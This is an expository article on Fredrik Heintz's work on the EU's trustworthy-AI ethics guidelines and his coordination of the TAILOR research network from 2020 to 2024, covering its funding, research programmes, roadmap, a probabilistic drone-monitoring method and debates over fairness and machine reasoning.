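# Fredrik Heintz and the TAILOR network for trustworthy AI

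## From the EU expert group to the winning bid, 2018 to 2020

Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden. From 2020 to 2024 he coordinated TAILOR, an EU-funded network of 54 universities, research institutes and companies that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. The coordinator of an EU project, together with a host institution, leads the partners and answers for them to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2019, the EU has used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Heintz belonged to the expert group that agreed on that definition.

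Heintz graduated from Linköping University in 2000, took his doctorate there in 2009 and became a full professor in September 2021, according to his staff page, *Fredrik Heintz*, so he was still an associate professor at the time of the TAILOR bid. He researches autonomous systems, such as unmanned aircraft, and stream reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from data as the data arrive.

### Learning, optimisation and reasoning

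TAILOR's full title was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI: Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization". The title names three approaches to AI that have largely separate research communities, though a team of drones looking for a lost hiker could use all three.

Learning means finding patterns in data. For example, a program learns to distinguish a person from a rock using thousands of labelled aerial photographs. Optimisation means searching for the best solution under constraints, such as dividing terrain among five drones so that they cover it as fast as possible before their batteries run out. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from explicit knowledge. Given the rule that no drone may enter an airport's airspace and the fact that a planned route crosses it, a program concludes that the route is forbidden.

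The case for combining them is that they have different weaknesses. A learned recogniser can handle blurred pictures, but it is hard to find out why it mistook a particular rock for a person. Anyone can check the conclusion about the airport line by line, but somebody has to write the rule down first.

Heintz's group worked on such combinations. In WASP's profile *Fredrik Heintz*, he describes working with his doctoral student Mattias Tiger to build learning and reasoning into the navigation of autonomous systems, to make them safer. Another student, Fredrik Präntare, worked on the optimisation problem of forming teams and assigning them tasks to get the best overall result. With a third, Johan Källström, Heintz studied learning with several goals at once. He and other researchers also argued, against the AI company DeepMind, that a single numerical reward is not enough to train a system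 for real problems. They reasoned that combining several goals into one number, with weights fixed beforehand, hides trade-offs that somebody ought to weigh.

### The High-Level Expert Group

In March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Under the *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group would recommend medium- and long-term policy, help involve a wider public in the discussion through an online forum called the European AI Alliance, and propose ethics guidelines. The Commission would not have to act on anything the group wrote.

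The Commission had planned for up to 30 members but appointed 52, out of nearly 500 applications. It announced the appointments on 14 June 2018 in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*. Officials assessed applicants on their expertise in AI or in a neighbouring field such as law, ethics or economics. Members received travel expenses but no pay. They had to adopt their texts by consensus or, if it came to a vote, by simple majority. Anyone who voted against a text or abstained could have a statement of their reasons annexed.

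Heintz applied because someone suggested it. In a September 2023 article published by the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), he said he was approached because he was chairman of the Swedish AI Society (SAIS) and director of WASP's graduate school. He did not say who approached him.

SAIS is an association of Swedish universities, organisations, researchers and students interested in AI. It dates from 1982, holds an annual conference, awards a prize for the best master's thesis and belongs to EurAI, the European federation of AI associations, according to SAIS's *About*. Heintz was its secretary from 2000 to 2010, when he became president, according to *Miscellaneous*, a page on his university website. He was still president when TAILOR won its funding. By early 2026, Amy Loutfi of Örebro University was signing SAIS announcements as president.

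WASP is Sweden's biggest research programme. It began in 2015, with Linköping University as host and private money from the Wallenberg foundations. Heintz helped write the application and ran the graduate school from the start until 2025. By March 2020 the school had more than 250 doctoral students. The invitation is easy to understand, since Heintz knew the Swedish field through SAIS and was training a good part of its next generation through WASP.

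Heintz was a member from Sweden but had no mandate to speak for the country, although the WASP article also calls him "Sweden's representative" in the expert group. Under the Commission's terms of appointment, applicants could join as individuals in a personal capacity, who had to act independently and in the public interest; as individuals representing an interest shared by several stakeholders; or as organisations, such as companies, universities and trade unions. The Commission could also invite other public bodies. None of these categories was a seat for a country, and the Commission planned separate joint meetings with representatives of the member states. Nationality mattered only because officials sought a geographic balance among the individual experts.

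### The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

The group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final version came out on 8 April 2019, and TALP (2019), a language technology centre in Barcelona, reproduced the announcement. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful (it respects applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment.

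From there the guidelines descend from the abstract to the practical. Heintz summarised the steps in slides for a Swedish audience in October 2020. At the top, as Heintz (2020), in *AI och EUs digitala framtid*, set them out, stand four principles drawn from fundamental rights:

- Respect for human autonomy: AI should complement and empower people.
- Prevention of harm: it should be safe and secure, and protect physical and mental integrity.
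- Fairness: its benefits and costs should fall equally and justly.
- Explicability: its purposes and capabilities should be open, and its decisions should come with explanations.

Seven requirements follow from the principles, and an organisation can examine its own system using a list of questions based on those requirements. Companies, public bodies and civil society groups tested a first version of the list in the second half of 2019. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), breaks the requirements down as follows.

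| Requirement | What the assessment list covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human autonomy; human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack; general safety; accuracy; reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; handling of data |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility; participation of stakeholders |
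| Societal and environmental well-being | Environment; work and skills; society at large and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability; risk management |

Researchers did not yet know how to deliver some of this. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive influence on their lives, for example when it rejects their loan application. But many systems reach decisions in ways that are hard for anyone to follow, and making them easier to follow can reduce their accuracy. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Wien, said the work on the guidelines had shown above all that explainability needed more research. TAILOR later took up that problem.

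### The argument over red lines

The sharpest public criticism came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry members then pressed the group to remove the term. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

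Metzinger (2019), in slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, objected in principle that guidelines that treat everything as a trade-off cannot account for situations in which no trade-off is ethically acceptable. He also blamed the group's make-up. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including the lobbying associations, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also thought it too dominated by industry.

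In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject anywhere. He called their central term, "trustworthy AI", "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some passages that were later cut, shared his disappointment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) also endorsed the charge that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay regulation.

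Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as the leading voice for removing the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In a Capgemini interview, *Unlocking the true potential of AI through its ethical implementation*, she argued more generally that many companies had been unready for the EU's data protection law, which had slowed European industry down. She therefore wanted new rules to be tested with the firms that must apply them. "I am not against regulation, I just want things to be done right," she said. This is a reasonable argument for testing an assessment list, but not for dropping a ban on citizen scoring.

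Some of the cuts came from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. Two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed, and it was reduced to a footnote recording that many members found such risks unrealistic. The account of who pushed for what on the red lines comes mainly from Metzinger and Pachl, who both lost the argument, though anyone can read the change in wording.

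Heintz does not appear to have answered Metzinger in public. His October 2020 slides cover the components, principles and requirements without mentioning red lines or the dispute. Slides record only part of a talk, and he had other occasions to raise the matter, including a lecture on the group's work that the European Liberal Forum (2020) scheduled for May of that year. His position on the deleted prohibitions is unknown.

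### CLAIRE and the ICT-48 call

While the expert group was starting work, European researchers were organising independently. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, went public on 18 June 2018, four days after the Commission named its experts. Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) started it with a vision document signed by 600 senior researchers and other supporters. According to CLAIRE's *About*, it represents its members' interests, promotes collaboration across borders and wants "AI made in Europe" to become a brand as well known as the physics laboratory CERN. It also campaigned for a central research facility for Europe. Ten members of the High-Level Expert Group were among its supporters.

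Heintz belonged to CLAIRE's Extended Core Team, which DFKI translates as "extended leadership team". He was close to the people running the association when the Commission offered funding, though he was not one of CLAIRE's founders.

The money came through a call for proposals, ICT-48, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres". The Commission wanted to link Europe's strongest AI centres, raise their joint capacity and make Europe more attractive to scientists. Applicants could submit proposals from 9 July to 13 November 2019. A budget table from the French Ministry of Education shows 48 million euros for research networks and 2 million for a "coordination and support action", a smaller project to tie the networks together. CERN's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (2019), a set of slides for prospective applicants, describes an expected total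 of up to four networks with about 12 million euros each. Leading figures from major research centres were to head each network, with strong industrial participation.

Over 130 universities and other organisations applied to join TAILOR, Linköping University (2020) reported when it announced the result on 19 March 2020. Heintz said partners were chosen for their quality and to cover the full range of expertise the project needed, and that "we also wanted all of Europe to be represented". The winning consortium had 55 partners from 20 countries; by that October, the network had 54 partners. Many of the groups that were not selected became network members, a looser form of attachment.

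The Commission chose three other networks alongside TAILOR. HumanE-AI-Net was to study AI that enhances human intelligence, AI4Media dealt with AI and the media, and ELISE dealt with machine learning. The support action went to VISION, with Hoos as coordinator. CLAIRE members had initiated TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media, so including VISION they had initiated or led four of the five funded projects. Robert-Jan Smits, a former head of the Commission's research department, called this "a great success for CLAIRE" in DFKI's press release *CLAIRE receives broad mandate*. He was by then president of Eindhoven University of Technology, a TAILOR partner.

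In March 2020 Heintz said that the Swedish investment in WASP had been one important factor in Linköping's ability to take a leading role in European AI. Three years later he said that the university had already shown it could run something large, and that people in Europe trusted it to do so again.

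## How TAILOR was built and run, 2020 to 2024

TAILOR began on 1 September 2020, during the covid pandemic. Heintz had to connect research groups in 20 countries when hardly anyone could travel, and the partners held no in-person project meetings during the first 18 months.

### Partners, money and dates

Published counts of TAILOR's partners range from 54 to 58. Linköping University announced a winning consortium of 55 in March 2020, but the project ran with 54. *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, on the EU's public database of research projects, CORDIS, shows 58 participants besides Linköping. Five of them are linked third parties, which are organisations attached to a partner that do some of the work but did not sign the grant agreement. Excluding those five and adding Linköping gives 54.

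The University of Bologna, itself a partner, lists TAILOR's partners by name. TAILOR had ten industry partners, though two, Statistics Netherlands and the Luxembourg Institute of Health, are public bodies. The eight companies were Bosch, Volkswagen, the car-parts maker ZF, Philips, ABB, the French electricity company EDF and the software firms Tieto and Engineering Ingegneria Informatica. The other 44 partners, which TAILOR divided into core partners and other research partners, were universities and research organisations such as Oxford, EPFL in Lausanne and the French computer science institute Inria. One partner could contain several research groups, and CLAIRE counted 88 of its members within the original 55 partners.

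Heintz had wanted all of Europe in the network. Six countries supplied two thirds of the partners. Germany and Italy had eight each, France and the Netherlands six, and Spain and the United Kingdom four. Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had five between them, and the Baltic states, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had none. The 20 countries also included Switzerland and Israel.

Around the partners stood a looser ring of member laboratories, over 100 of them according to Linköping University's *TAILOR*.

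The EU contributed 12 million euros. Split evenly, that would have given each partner about 222,000 euros, or about 55,000 a year for four years, which is less than the cost of one full-time researcher in much of western Europe. TAILOR could pay for people to meet, write and train students together, but the partners had to provide most of the research capacity from their existing resources.

TAILOR was due to run for 36 months, ending on 31 August 2023. *H2020*, a record of the project from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, another partner, gives the actual end date as 31 August 2024. The pandemic is the most likely reason for the delay. A TAILOR training schedule shows that the first summer school, in Bologna, slipped from the project's eighth month to its thirteenth.

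### Five research programmes

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Heintz, 2024), presented to an audience in Stockholm, lists TAILOR's four instruments: a research roadmap, five basic research programmes that divided the field between them, a Connectivity Fund for outsiders, and collaboration among the partners.

- **Trustworthy AI** dealt with the properties a system needs before people have reason to trust it: explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability.
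- **Integration of AI paradigms and representations** looked for common formal languages in which a learned model and a set of explicit rules can work together.
- **Deciding and learning how to act** concerned autonomous systems that plan their actions and improve with experience.
- **Learning and reasoning in social contexts** covered systems that have to take account of people and of other systems.
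- **Automated AI** aimed to automate the choice and tuning of AI methods, so that organisations with few specialists can use them safely.

On explainability, for example, TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* distinguishes between systems that people can follow from the start and opaque systems whose logic somebody has to reconstruct afterwards. Researchers can reconstruct it by training a simpler model to imitate the whole system, or by explaining one decision at a time. For a rejected loan application, the explanation might include the factors that mattered most, or the smallest rise in income that would have led to approval.

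Even a good explanation of this sort can mislead, because most learning methods find correlations, while people base decisions on causes. Methods for learning causes from data existed, but they had trouble with thousands of variables and with hidden factors that influence both a supposed cause and its effect.

Heintz's own group worked on privacy. Hospitals hold records that would be useful for research but cannot share them. The group trained a model on the sensitive records to capture their statistical pattern, then used it to generate artificial records. These have to be checked to see whether they are accurate enough to be useful and whether they still reveal anything sensitive. Heintz and his colleagues also tried to keep unfair bias in the original records out of the artificial ones.

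### Workshops with industry and the public sector

To help researchers work on problems that people outside universities actually have, TAILOR ran a series of Theme Development Workshops with CLAIRE, HumanE-AI-Net and VISION. Each workshop brought AI researchers together with people from one sector. The first three covered the public sector, future mobility and healthcare.

In the public sector workshop, experts proposed certifying AI systems and keeping a register of the algorithms that authorities use. They also wanted a clearer definition of trustworthy AI. They thought the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements were still valid, but fairness and transparency mean different things in different settings. Checking the safety of the technology alone also cannot establish that the service around it is safe.

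Participants in the mobility workshop raised the problem that a self-driving car should perhaps be allowed to break a traffic rule in an emergency, but a car that may break rules is much harder to certify. They also discussed how a system could measure its own uncertainty and hand control to a person when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

The best argument for TAILOR's central idea came from healthcare. Learned models need many examples, but rare diseases have few patients. The experts suggested combining the few available records with explicit medical knowledge, such as databases of how genes and proteins interact, to make up for some of the missing data. They also discussed federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending their records to one another. The finished model is then difficult to test because nobody has all the original data in one place.

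### The roadmap

The roadmap was meant to set the direction for TAILOR's research and to influence what the European Commission would fund after the project ended. It covers 2022 to 2030. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria were its main authors, with an editorial board drawn from the partners. Heintz, as coordinator, presented it in public.

To consult on its roadmap for trustworthy AI, TAILOR first sent a questionnaire to an extended board, which included the leaders of the research programmes, but got too few replies to build a roadmap on. It then collected material at workshops within each programme and added the results of the three industry workshops. TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) reports that more than 80 people discussed the draft in February 2022. That June, only organisations in the network could comment,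 but TAILOR promised other AI projects and associations a say in version two.

The roadmap also has a separate section on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, because they had gained momentum since the partners wrote their proposal in 2019. Its recommendations fall into three areas.

| Area | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods for evaluating how trustworthy a system is | Tools that audit a system continuously and correct problems as they arise |
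| Science | Formal languages that people can read; ways to combine explicit models with data in autonomous systems; better benchmarks for automated AI | Autonomous systems that recognise a questionable decision and call for human supervision; computational models of beliefs, goals and emotions; automated AI for small firms and public authorities |
| Innovation | Reusable combinations of methods, with ways to validate them; explanations suited to developers, experts, regulators and citizens | "Trust by design": building and verifying critical systems against legal, social and technical criteria |

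The roadmap calls for methods that companies can use, for each trust requirement, to assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, repair one that does not, and design a new one that will. This is more useful than another statement of principles, because a company already running a system mostly needs to assess and repair it.

However, the text lacks detail as a spending plan. For example, its recommendation to "develop methods for measuring and evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems" has no budget, date or responsible institution. The text acknowledges that its priorities and timing are unsettled and leaves both to a second and final version.

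Linköping University (2022) presented the roadmap that September as a first step towards standardisation, meant for decision-makers and research funders. In December 2024, after TAILOR had ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described it as the first version. That entry, on an EU platform for sharing AI resources, may just repeat older text from the project's website.

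### The Connectivity Fund and joint training

The Connectivity Fund had 1.5 million euros for research visits and workshops and paid up to 60,000 euros for each, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size.

Under the rules in TAILOR's *Visit AI Labs across Europe*, the fund supported visits of one to twelve months between a TAILOR laboratory and one outside the network, in either direction. Two TAILOR partners could not use it to visit each other. Either kind of laboratory could host a workshop, but only participants from outside TAILOR could have their costs paid. This was a sensible design, because a network of 54 well-connected institutions could otherwise have kept the money among themselves.

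Applicants had to live in Europe, show a record of AI research and have an invitation from the host. The *Call for applications* on Futurium, the Commission's discussion platform, gives three deadlines a year and refers applicants to a scientific board. TAILOR particularly wanted visits that would help young researchers, bring in missing expertise or link it to other European AI projects. It could also use workshops to respond quickly to unexpected developments. The fund took its last applications on 30 April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*.

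TAILOR's partners surveyed one another's doctoral programmes and planned a joint curriculum, online courses and three summer schools, in Bologna, Barcelona and Lancaster. TAILOR, the other three ICT-48 networks and VISION also founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which gives doctoral students access to teaching and expertise from all five projects.

### The Handbook

TAILOR's *Handbook of Trustworthy AI* was meant to supply a common language for the field. People from different branches of AI often use the same word for different things. Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council, who worked on the Handbook, said in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that the field lacked common terms and definitions.

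The TAILOR Handbook of Trustworthy AI is a free online encyclopaedia for students, researchers and non-experts, and by April 2024 it had 30 contributors. Its chapters follow the expert group's seven requirements. Each entry explains a concept and why it matters, then covers the main problems, known solutions and recent research. The privacy chapter, for instance, distinguishes pseudonymisation from anonymisation. Replacing a patient's name with a code is pseudonymisation, because someone who knows the patient's age, postcode and date of admission may still be able to identify the record.

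The coverage is uneven, as TAILOR acknowledges in the introduction. There is more on privacy than on data governance, and more on explaining opaque systems after the fact than on making them transparent. There is also more on the energy and resources AI consumes than on its possible effects on society, including those on work and democracy, which the expert group also listed.

TAILOR scheduled the first version for month 22 (June 2022) and the second for month 46 (June 2024). Heintz described a process for adding the Handbook's material to Wikipedia without losing control of the original text.

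### The work of the coordinator

Partners led the separate parts of TAILOR, while Heintz and Linköping University coordinated the project, answered to the Commission and represented the network to outsiders. Heintz did not write the roadmap or the Handbook himself.

As WASP noted in a September 2023 article, coordinating an EU project brings a researcher no direct scientific reward. EU rules also differ from university rules, which can leave the individual researcher with administrative costs. Heintz still saw many advantages. He called the work "a unique opportunity to participate in new contexts" and said it helped him build networks. He also said that what he and his colleagues had learned from running WASP was extremely valuable in running TAILOR.

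Heintz said that researchers who want to influence research policy have to fit in with how the EU works, by always being available and quickly dropping other things when officials want input. He thought too few researchers knew they could affect major calls for proposals.

### Adra and the new call

TAILOR advised the Commission on its research programme, but Heintz described the network's influence as indirect, through the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra). Five European organisations founded Adra in May 2021: CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI from AI research, the data association BDVA, and euRobotics. Adra is the private side of a partnership with the Commission and brings together researchers, companies and the public sector.

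Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of over 95 billion euros. AI falls under its Cluster 4, which covers digital technology, industry and space. The Commission publishes work programmes that set out which projects it will pay for, and researchers then apply. By 2023 Heintz sat on Adra's board and led its working group on new work programmes and calls in Cluster 4. Members of Adra, including Linköping University, gave written comments as a reference group.

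Heintz found the Commission responsive. He told WASP that the latest Cluster 4 calls included "an entirely new call" that reflected what he and his colleagues had thought necessary. He did not name the call, so it is unclear from his account whether it came from TAILOR's recommendations or from other members of Adra. His account is good evidence that his working group could get a subject into the calls, although he led the group and is the only source.

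National governments also discuss the work programmes with the Commission, so Adra was only one source of input. In Sweden, the innovation agency Vinnova and the Swedish National Space Agency prepare the government's position with help from a separate reference group.

TAILOR and Adra had people and subjects in common. Milano was an editor of the 2020 research agenda for the AI, data and robotics partnership, and TAILOR studied that agenda before writing its own roadmap. By November 2023, while TAILOR was still running, Adra (2023) had a version of the next agenda, with recommendations for the 2025 to 2027 work programmes. Heintz was its lead editor, and Schoenauer contributed. *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026), the January 2026 edition, has six priorities, including trustworthy general-purpose systems and tools for complying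 with regulation. Both are close to what TAILOR had recommended. Because the same people worked on the documents and each group read the other's work, it is hard to say which ideas started where.

### Measured output

By the end of February 2022, 18 months in, TAILOR had produced over 100 scientific articles, according to CORDIS. More than 50 were "A-level", meaning they appeared in top-ranked venues. The network had also organised or co-organised at least five conferences and many workshops.

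Only a little over 14 of the early articles, about one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. That is a weak figure for a project meant to connect separate groups. When the networks won their funding, Heintz told Linköping University (2020) that they were for "research that no single organisation can do". The low figure is understandable, because nobody could meet and an article published in a project's first year often reports work that began before it. The other articles may still have benefited from the network's discussions, but the count cannot show that, and many of the partners were strong enough to have published in leading venues without TAILOR.

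These figures cover less than half of the project's eventual 48 months. The share of joint articles after travel resumed would be a fairer test, but CORDIS's figures stop too early to show it. TAILOR remained active and held its fourth conference, "Trustworthy AI from Lab to market", in Lisbon in June 2024. IMU's *Presentation at Trustworthy AI conference* (2024) describes a talk there by a team that included researchers from the National Technical University of Athens, which was not one of the 54 partners. They presented a system of cooperating language-model agents to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Two other EU projects had paid for their research, so the talk is evidence of TAILOR's reach, not part of its output.

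In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, published a report on the Commission's AI policy. The audit covered EU-funded AI research, among other subjects (Pingen, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, 2024). The auditors criticised the Commission for not checking on projects after they had ended and for lacking an "accurate overview" of the AI projects it funded, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). They also blamed weak leadership on a fragmented set of departments and agencies.

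These findings were about EU policy as a whole, so they don't show whether TAILOR succeeded. Neither does a figure in the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), which puts Europe and Central Asia's combined share of the world's AI patent filings at 4% in 2021. A basic research network barely a year old could hardly have changed that. The missing follow-up matters more, because TAILOR set out to raise Europe's research capacity, keep talented people in Europe and get its methods into industry, and success at any of these would show mostly after August 2024.

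## The case Heintz made for European research, 2020 to 2024

While he led TAILOR, Heintz argued that trustworthy AI would probably have to combine learning with reasoning, and that Europe should fund the research to join them. Both arguments started from his view that Europe had already chosen to pursue AI it could trust. AI4EU (2021), an EU project for sharing AI resources, announced his talk of 3 February 2021 with the words "we do not want just any AI. We want AI that we can trust."

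### Learning joined to reasoning

Heintz stated the scientific claim most plainly in his slides of 4 April 2024, where he wrote that trustworthy AI "will most likely require" integrating data-driven learning with knowledge-driven reasoning. He described safety, explainability, fairness and accountability as research problems that were still mostly unsolved.

Heintz (2022) gave his examples in an earlier set of slides, *Hybrid AI for Trustworthy AI*, for a workshop on 2 November 2022. One was causal models, which use both data and people's assumptions about what causes what, and produce explanations as well as predictions. He also reported that his group had used machine learning to find rules of thumb for assigning tasks to teams, and that these worked better than the conventional ones. His most detailed example was a monitor for drones.

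### Monitoring a drone

Tiger and Heintz published the method in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2020), before TAILOR began. TAILOR helped pay for a follow-up paper in 2021, according to Linköping University.

Engineers cannot foresee every situation a drone will meet, so something has to monitor it in flight. A simple monitor could check that the drone always stays above 3 metres, to protect people on the ground. But the drone can only estimate its altitude, with varying accuracy. Similarly, a drone that appears to be just outside a no-fly zone might have a 10% chance of being inside it, or 40% if the GPS signal is worse. A fixed safety margin has to be large enough for the worst case, and an extra five metres, for example, might be safe but prevent the drone from doing its job.

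Tiger and Heintz put the probability into the rule itself. It must always be at least 99% probable that the drone is above 3 metres. The rule can also refer to the future:

always (Pr(altitude₂|₀ > 3) ≥ 0.99)

Here "2|0" means a prediction, made now, of the altitude two seconds from now.

A statistical model makes the predictions, and a logical program checks them against the rule. After each sensor reading, the program rewrites the rule into what remains to be checked, so it can report a violation during the flight without waiting for a complete recording. Tiger and Heintz proved that this rewriting gives the correct answer. In their examples, a standard statistical filter makes the predictions using a motion model chosen by the engineer. By 2022 Heintz was presenting the same logic together with models learned from recorded movements.

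Suppose two drones are flying straight at each other, 9 metres apart and closing at 3 metres per second. Coming within 1 metre counts as a collision, and the rule allows at most a 1% chance of a collision two seconds from now. The numbers are invented.

| Moment | Estimated distance | Standard deviation | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 m | 0.5 m | Practically zero |
| In two seconds, poor GPS | 3 m | 1 m | 2.3% |
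| In two seconds, good GPS | 3 m | 0.5 m | 0.003% |

When GPS is poor, the monitor reports a violation immediately and the drone can turn away, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and the predicted distance looks safe. The drone can continue until the next reading if GPS is good. A rule that didn't use probabilities would treat both cases the same.

If the model underestimates the chance of a collision, the monitor will show the rule as satisfied until it is too late, so Tiger and Heintz require predictions that err on the side of caution. They also suggest comparing earlier predictions with what happened, which can expose a bad model, but only after it has been wrong. A model learned from ordinary flights is most likely to be wrong in a situation that nobody recorded.

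The monitor can also miss short violations. In one of the paper's examples, it gets one reading per second and misses a drone sinking below 3 metres for 0.4 seconds between two readings. It is certain to catch only violations that last at least as long as the longest gap between readings. Filling the gaps with estimated values catches more violations but also causes more false alarms.

The implementation describes all uncertainty with bell curves, which fit some situations poorly. If a drone is about to pass a tree on either the left or the right, a single bell curve puts its most probable position in the tree. The rewriting method also assumes complete information about the drone's situation at every moment. De Leng and Heintz pointed this out in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty* (2019) and worked on an approximate version for cases where some information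 is missing. Work on this family of logics continues with *pacSTL* (2025), which starts from the same problem, that the standard version cannot express uncertainty.

The example makes a good case for combining the two approaches in a machine that moves among people, because the predictor has no information about what is forbidden and the rule cannot be applied without an estimate. The example does not show that every trustworthy system has to be built this way.

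### ChatGPT and the proof checker

In his April 2024 slides, Heintz asked "Can you Trust ChatGPT?" and answered "No!" He wrote that there was very little information about its training data, that it confidently made things up, and that its references could be false or irrelevant. He also described its knowledge as "stuck in time" and said it could not "count or draw logical conclusions", but he still considered it useful.

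The remark about logic is now out of date. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof after several wrong attempts. He thought it almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). Less than a year later an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson acknowledged in "Enough with all the world-historic milestones". In November 2026 he reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that AI had proved a conjecture he had co-authored about the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has certified the proof.

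These results refute the claim that learned models cannot reason, but Heintz's case did not rest on that claim alone. They remove one of his reasons for distrusting ChatGPT and weaken any version of his thesis in which learning supplies the perception and a separate system has to supply the logic. He seems not to have thought that the models' weakness at reasoning was permanent. In the same talk he presented TrustLLM, a language-model project he also coordinated, which aimed in part to improve multi-step reasoning.

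But his thesis was about trust, and the proofs partly support it. Lean is a reasoning system that accepts a step only if it follows from explicit rules. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

One of OpenAI's ten results settled a problem that the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen had worked on since he was a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he had not yet looked at the write-up but presumed the proof was correct, and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version. He was willing to believe a learned model's answer before reading it, at least partly because Lean, a rule-based program, had reportedly checked it. The drone monitor also pairs a learned model with a rule-based check.

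The support is limited because human experts can check a proof too, as they did for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Mathematicians using Lean could also write down exactly what they wanted to prove, an advantage that most applications of AI lack. For example, nobody can yet write down exactly what "treat people fairly" means.

### Why fairness is not yet a specification

In an interview that Linköping University (2022) published on 30 September 2022, Heintz asked whether justice means giving everyone an equal share of resources or giving each person what they need to reach the same level. He said that philosophers had debated the definition for hundreds of years and that such questions would take time to answer.

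Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has to divide twelve hours of tutoring between two pupils, one of whom needs three hours to pass an exam and the other nine. If it divides the hours equally, each pupil gets six and the second fails. If it divides them by need, both pass, but the first gets a third as much help as the second. A program can carry out either instruction, but the word "fair" doesn't specify which one its owner meant.

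The fairness principle in the Ethics Guidelines does not answer the question, because it requires a distribution to be both equal and just, and in the tutoring example a distribution can be one without the other. An engineer needs a rule more like the drone rule, with a measurable quantity and a limit.

His own group had to make such a choice for its artificial patient records. The 2022 slides distinguish formal equality between groups from substantive equality. The group tested for substantive equality partly by measuring how much predictions about intensive-care patients differed between Black and White patients. That measure is a specification because anyone can calculate the gap, but a hospital might have good reasons to choose another.

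### What Europe should do

In October 2020, Heintz said that Europe was strong in AI research but short of skills and investment, and that its industry had been slow to digitalise. He noted that the Commission was aiming for 20 billion euros of AI investment a year, with 3 billion from its own budget and the hope of six times as much from the private sector. His priorities for Europe in 2021 included long-term funding, simpler funding instruments and the central research facility that CLAIRE proposed.

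In the September 2022 interview he added that common standards for AI would be possible only if basic research came first. He thought the field was in its infancy and that people would find the AI of 2022 "pretty primitive" in 50 years. *AI, dal Cern europeo a un ecosistema per la manifattura* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) argues instead that to compete with the United States and China, Europe has to turn its research into practical applications, especially in industry. The fairness example supports Heintz's position on standards, since a company cannot apply a standard that nobody knows how to write. It is weaker support on competitiveness, because the leap in machine reasoning after 2024 came largely from American companies with enormous computing power.

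Heintz also complained that legal specialists without expertise in AI were writing many of the legal proposals in the EU and its member states. "Legislation and standards must be based on knowledge," he said. Researchers can tell legislators that a requirement is impossible to measure, or that two requirements conflict. But they have no special authority to decide whether to divide the tutoring equally or by need, and Heintz did not claim they did.

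### The proposal for a "CERN for AI"

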